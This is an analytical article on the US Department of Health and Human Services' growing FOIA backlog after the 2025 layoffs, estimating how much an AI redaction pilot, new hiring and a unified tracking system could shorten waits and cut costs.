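On 27 March 2025 HHS announced that it would cut its workforce from 82,000 to 62,000. On 1 April more than 2,000 CDC employees, including everyone in the CDC's FOIA office, received layoff notices, according to a court filing by HHS (2025). The Office of the Secretary then took over FOIA work for the CDC, the Administration for Children and Families and the Administration for Community Living.

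The change seems to have gone badly at first, judging by the quarterly figures. From January to March 2025, the Office of the Secretary, the CDC and the Administration for Children and Families together closed about 1,050 requests. From April to June, when the Office of the Secretary was handling requests for all three, it closed 111. HHS was also moving to a new tracking system that year, so some closed requests may be missing from the count.

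HHS gives other reasons for the backlog. It says it received more requests than in any year since 2013, many of them for officials' messages containing particular political terms, which can return thousands of pages. HHS was also defending about 200 FOIA lawsuits. These are real burdens, but HHS received only about 3,200 more requests than in 2024, so even if it had answered none of the additional ones, they would not account for the whole 5,675-request increase in its backlog.

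Staff losses also only partly explain the growth in backlogs. Across the 25 agencies that OGIS compared, FOIA staff fell by 16% and backlogs rose by 27%, but the Treasury lost 39% of its staff and its backlog barely changed. At HHS, though, the timing of the drop in closed requests makes the layoffs a likely cause.

HHS defended the mergers in court by arguing that its offices had handled FOIA unevenly and that the department accounted for 26% of the government's FOIA litigation costs. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group that sued over the closure of the CDC office, set out its objections in *Plaintiffs Counter Statement of Disputed Facts* (2025). The cost argument is weak if the mergers slow HHS down, because the department says most of the lawsuits start when it misses a deadline.

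HHS next plans to put six of its nine request centres on one tracking system: the Office of the Secretary, NIH, the Indian Health Service, the Health Resources and Services Administration, the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration, and the research agency ARPA-H. In the spring of 2025, these six received about 15% of HHS's requests but had over half of the backlog. A single system should make it easier to spot repeated requests and compare offices, but it will not review any pages. The move has already delayed HHS's publication of some quarterly figures.

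### Whether AI adds to staff or replaces them

HHS says the AI tool "will not replace human decision-making". That commits HHS to having people approve redactions, but not to any staffing level. HHS's *Ensuring Fair and Effective FOIA Administration* sets out a plan for the Office of the Secretary to hire at least ten federal employees and about 20 contractors in the 2026 financial year, alongside the AI pilot. Kennedy had also told the Daily Caller News Foundation that HHS would restore its FOIA capacity.

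Critics point out that the cuts came first. CEPR's *At HHS, Kennedy Should Push for Proactive Transparency*, from the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank, argues that the loss of FOIA staff upended his promise of transparency. The problem extends well beyond HHS. More than 600 information specialists have resigned or been fired across the government since Trump's second term began, according to Shaw (2026), in *Is There Anyone Who Can Respond to My FOIA Requests?*

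HHS lost about 34 full-time FOIA employees in 2025. Its hiring plan would bring in nearly as many people, but mostly contractors, who may know less about the department's records. The AI will mostly add to HHS's capacity if the hiring is completed. Otherwise it will in practice fill in for the employees who left, whether or not HHS bought it for that purpose. The 2026 staffing figures should show which happened.

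### Why faster redaction may not shorten waits much

Suppose an office receives 1,000 requests a month and closes 900, so its backlog grows by 100 a month. Review takes half of the staff time on each request, and AI cuts review time by 60%, after counting the time people spend checking its work. A request that used to take ten hours now takes seven, with two for review and five for everything else. The same staff can therefore close 900 ÷ 0.7, or about 1,286, requests a month. The backlog then shrinks by 286 a month, and a backlog of 10,000 takes about 35 months to clear.

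The result depends heavily on how much of the work is review:

| Review's share of staff time | Requests closed a month with AI | Time to clear 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,059 | About 14 years |
| 50% | 1,286 | About 35 months |
| 75% | 1,636 | About 16 months |

HHS has not published this share, and it probably varies a great deal between requests. About half of the requests that agencies across the government closed in 2025 never reached the stage of applying exemptions, mostly because there were no records or the request was improper. AI redaction doesn't speed these up, although they usually take less time than the rest. A request for thousands of emails should benefit much more.

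Even for large requests, faster marking would speed up only part of the work in a lawsuit. The Office of the Secretary released about 60,000 pages in litigation during the year covered by the May report. At the speeds in HHS's tests, the pilot system could do the first marking of that many pages in 26 to 37 hours. But HHS says each case also needs repeated reviews, as well as meetings with subject experts, its own lawyers and the Justice Department.

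The gain in the example is also easy to lose. The backlog would stop shrinking if requests rose by 29%, to 1,290 a month, or if staff were cut by 22%. After an 18% cut, the same size as HHS's in 2025, the office would close only about 1,050 requests a month and need more than 15 years to clear the backlog of 10,000.

HHS's goals for the 2026 financial year are poorly matched. It aimed to close at least 8% more requests than in 2025, or about 51,300 in total, and to reduce the backlog by at least 5%. If it again received 55,000 requests, closing 51,300 would leave another 3,700 unanswered. It would need to close roughly 56,000, about 18% more than in 2025, to shrink the backlog by 5%. HHS also aimed to cut the average time for simple requests by 10%, to about 45 days, which would still be far longer than in 2024.

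### More requests, some of them written by AI

Federal agencies received a record 1,707,197 requests in the 2025 financial year, 14% more than the year before. They also closed a record number, but their total backlog rose by 27%, to 339,671. Requests had risen by 25% in 2024. Brechner's *FOIA requests, denials, backlogs, delays, costs surge in FY 2024* quotes a Justice Department official who called that increase "unprecedented" but could not comment on its causes.

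AI is a plausible cause of the increase in requests and appeals. A chatbot can write a FOIA request in seconds and adapt it for 20 agencies, and many people already use chatbots to write appeals. Appeals across the government rose by 59% in 2025, much faster than requests. But agencies do not report how many requests or appeals AI wrote, and the totals have other explanations. The Department of Homeland Security, which handles large numbers of requests for immigration files, accounts for more than half of the increase in requests. HHS attributes its own increase to political interest and does not mention AI.

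The rise in requests to the Department of Education is not enough to explain its growing backlog. *A tale of two agencies* (Blutstein, 2026) reports that the department received 5,266 requests in 2025, up from 4,560. Even if AI generated all 706 additional requests, they would be only 13% of the year's total. AI may also have written many requests that people would otherwise have written themselves, but those would not add to the workload. The backlog grew by 2,085, about three times the increase in requests, while the department's FOIA staff fell from 110 to 51. The department closed 3,916 requests, including 1,508 that requesters had withdrawn.

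The number of requests could still grow quickly because writing one now takes almost no effort, and answering each one can take weeks. AI could also reduce the work if it helped people describe records precisely or find ones that are already public. HHS's new website might help with this, but only for records that more than one person wants.

### Whether the system will save millions

HHS does not say how many millions of dollars it expects the system to save or over how many years, and it has not published the calculation.

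The Anata contract cost about $3.7 million for seven months, a rate of $6.3 million a year, though HHS may pay a different price now. The department spent $49.8 million on processing in 2025, or about $150,000 per full-time-equivalent FOIA worker. At those rates, the system would have to save the work of roughly 42 full-time workers, or 13% of HHS's FOIA workforce, to pay for itself.

That is possible if the whole department uses it. If review accounts for half of processing costs and the AI cuts review costs by 60%, HHS would save about $15 million a year, or nearly $9 million after paying for the system. But a supplier would probably charge more for use on that scale, and CMS and the FDA are developing their own tools.

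A pilot in one office is much less likely to break even. If the system saves three minutes of staff time a page, HHS would need to process nearly 900,000 pages to recover the $3.7 million. The two document tests it has described covered 57,900 pages, which at the same rate would save about $240,000 of staff time. Agencies run pilots to learn whether a system works, so this shortfall would not make the pilot a waste of money, but most of the savings HHS forecasts would have to come later.

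HHS's combined processing and litigation costs fell by $24 million in 2025, almost entirely before the Anata contract began, while the backlog grew by 45%. Lower spending alone would therefore not prove that the AI saved money. A fairer measure would be the cost per closed request, including the price of the system, with mistakes and waiting times reported separately.

HHS also cannot count the same saved hours toward both faster answers and lower staff costs. If analysts spend those hours on overdue requests, the public gets faster answers, but the department still has to pay the analysts. If HHS employs fewer analysts instead, it gives up some or all of the capacity it needs to clear the backlog. The main exception is litigation, because answering more requests on time would prevent some lawsuits and save money without cutting staff.
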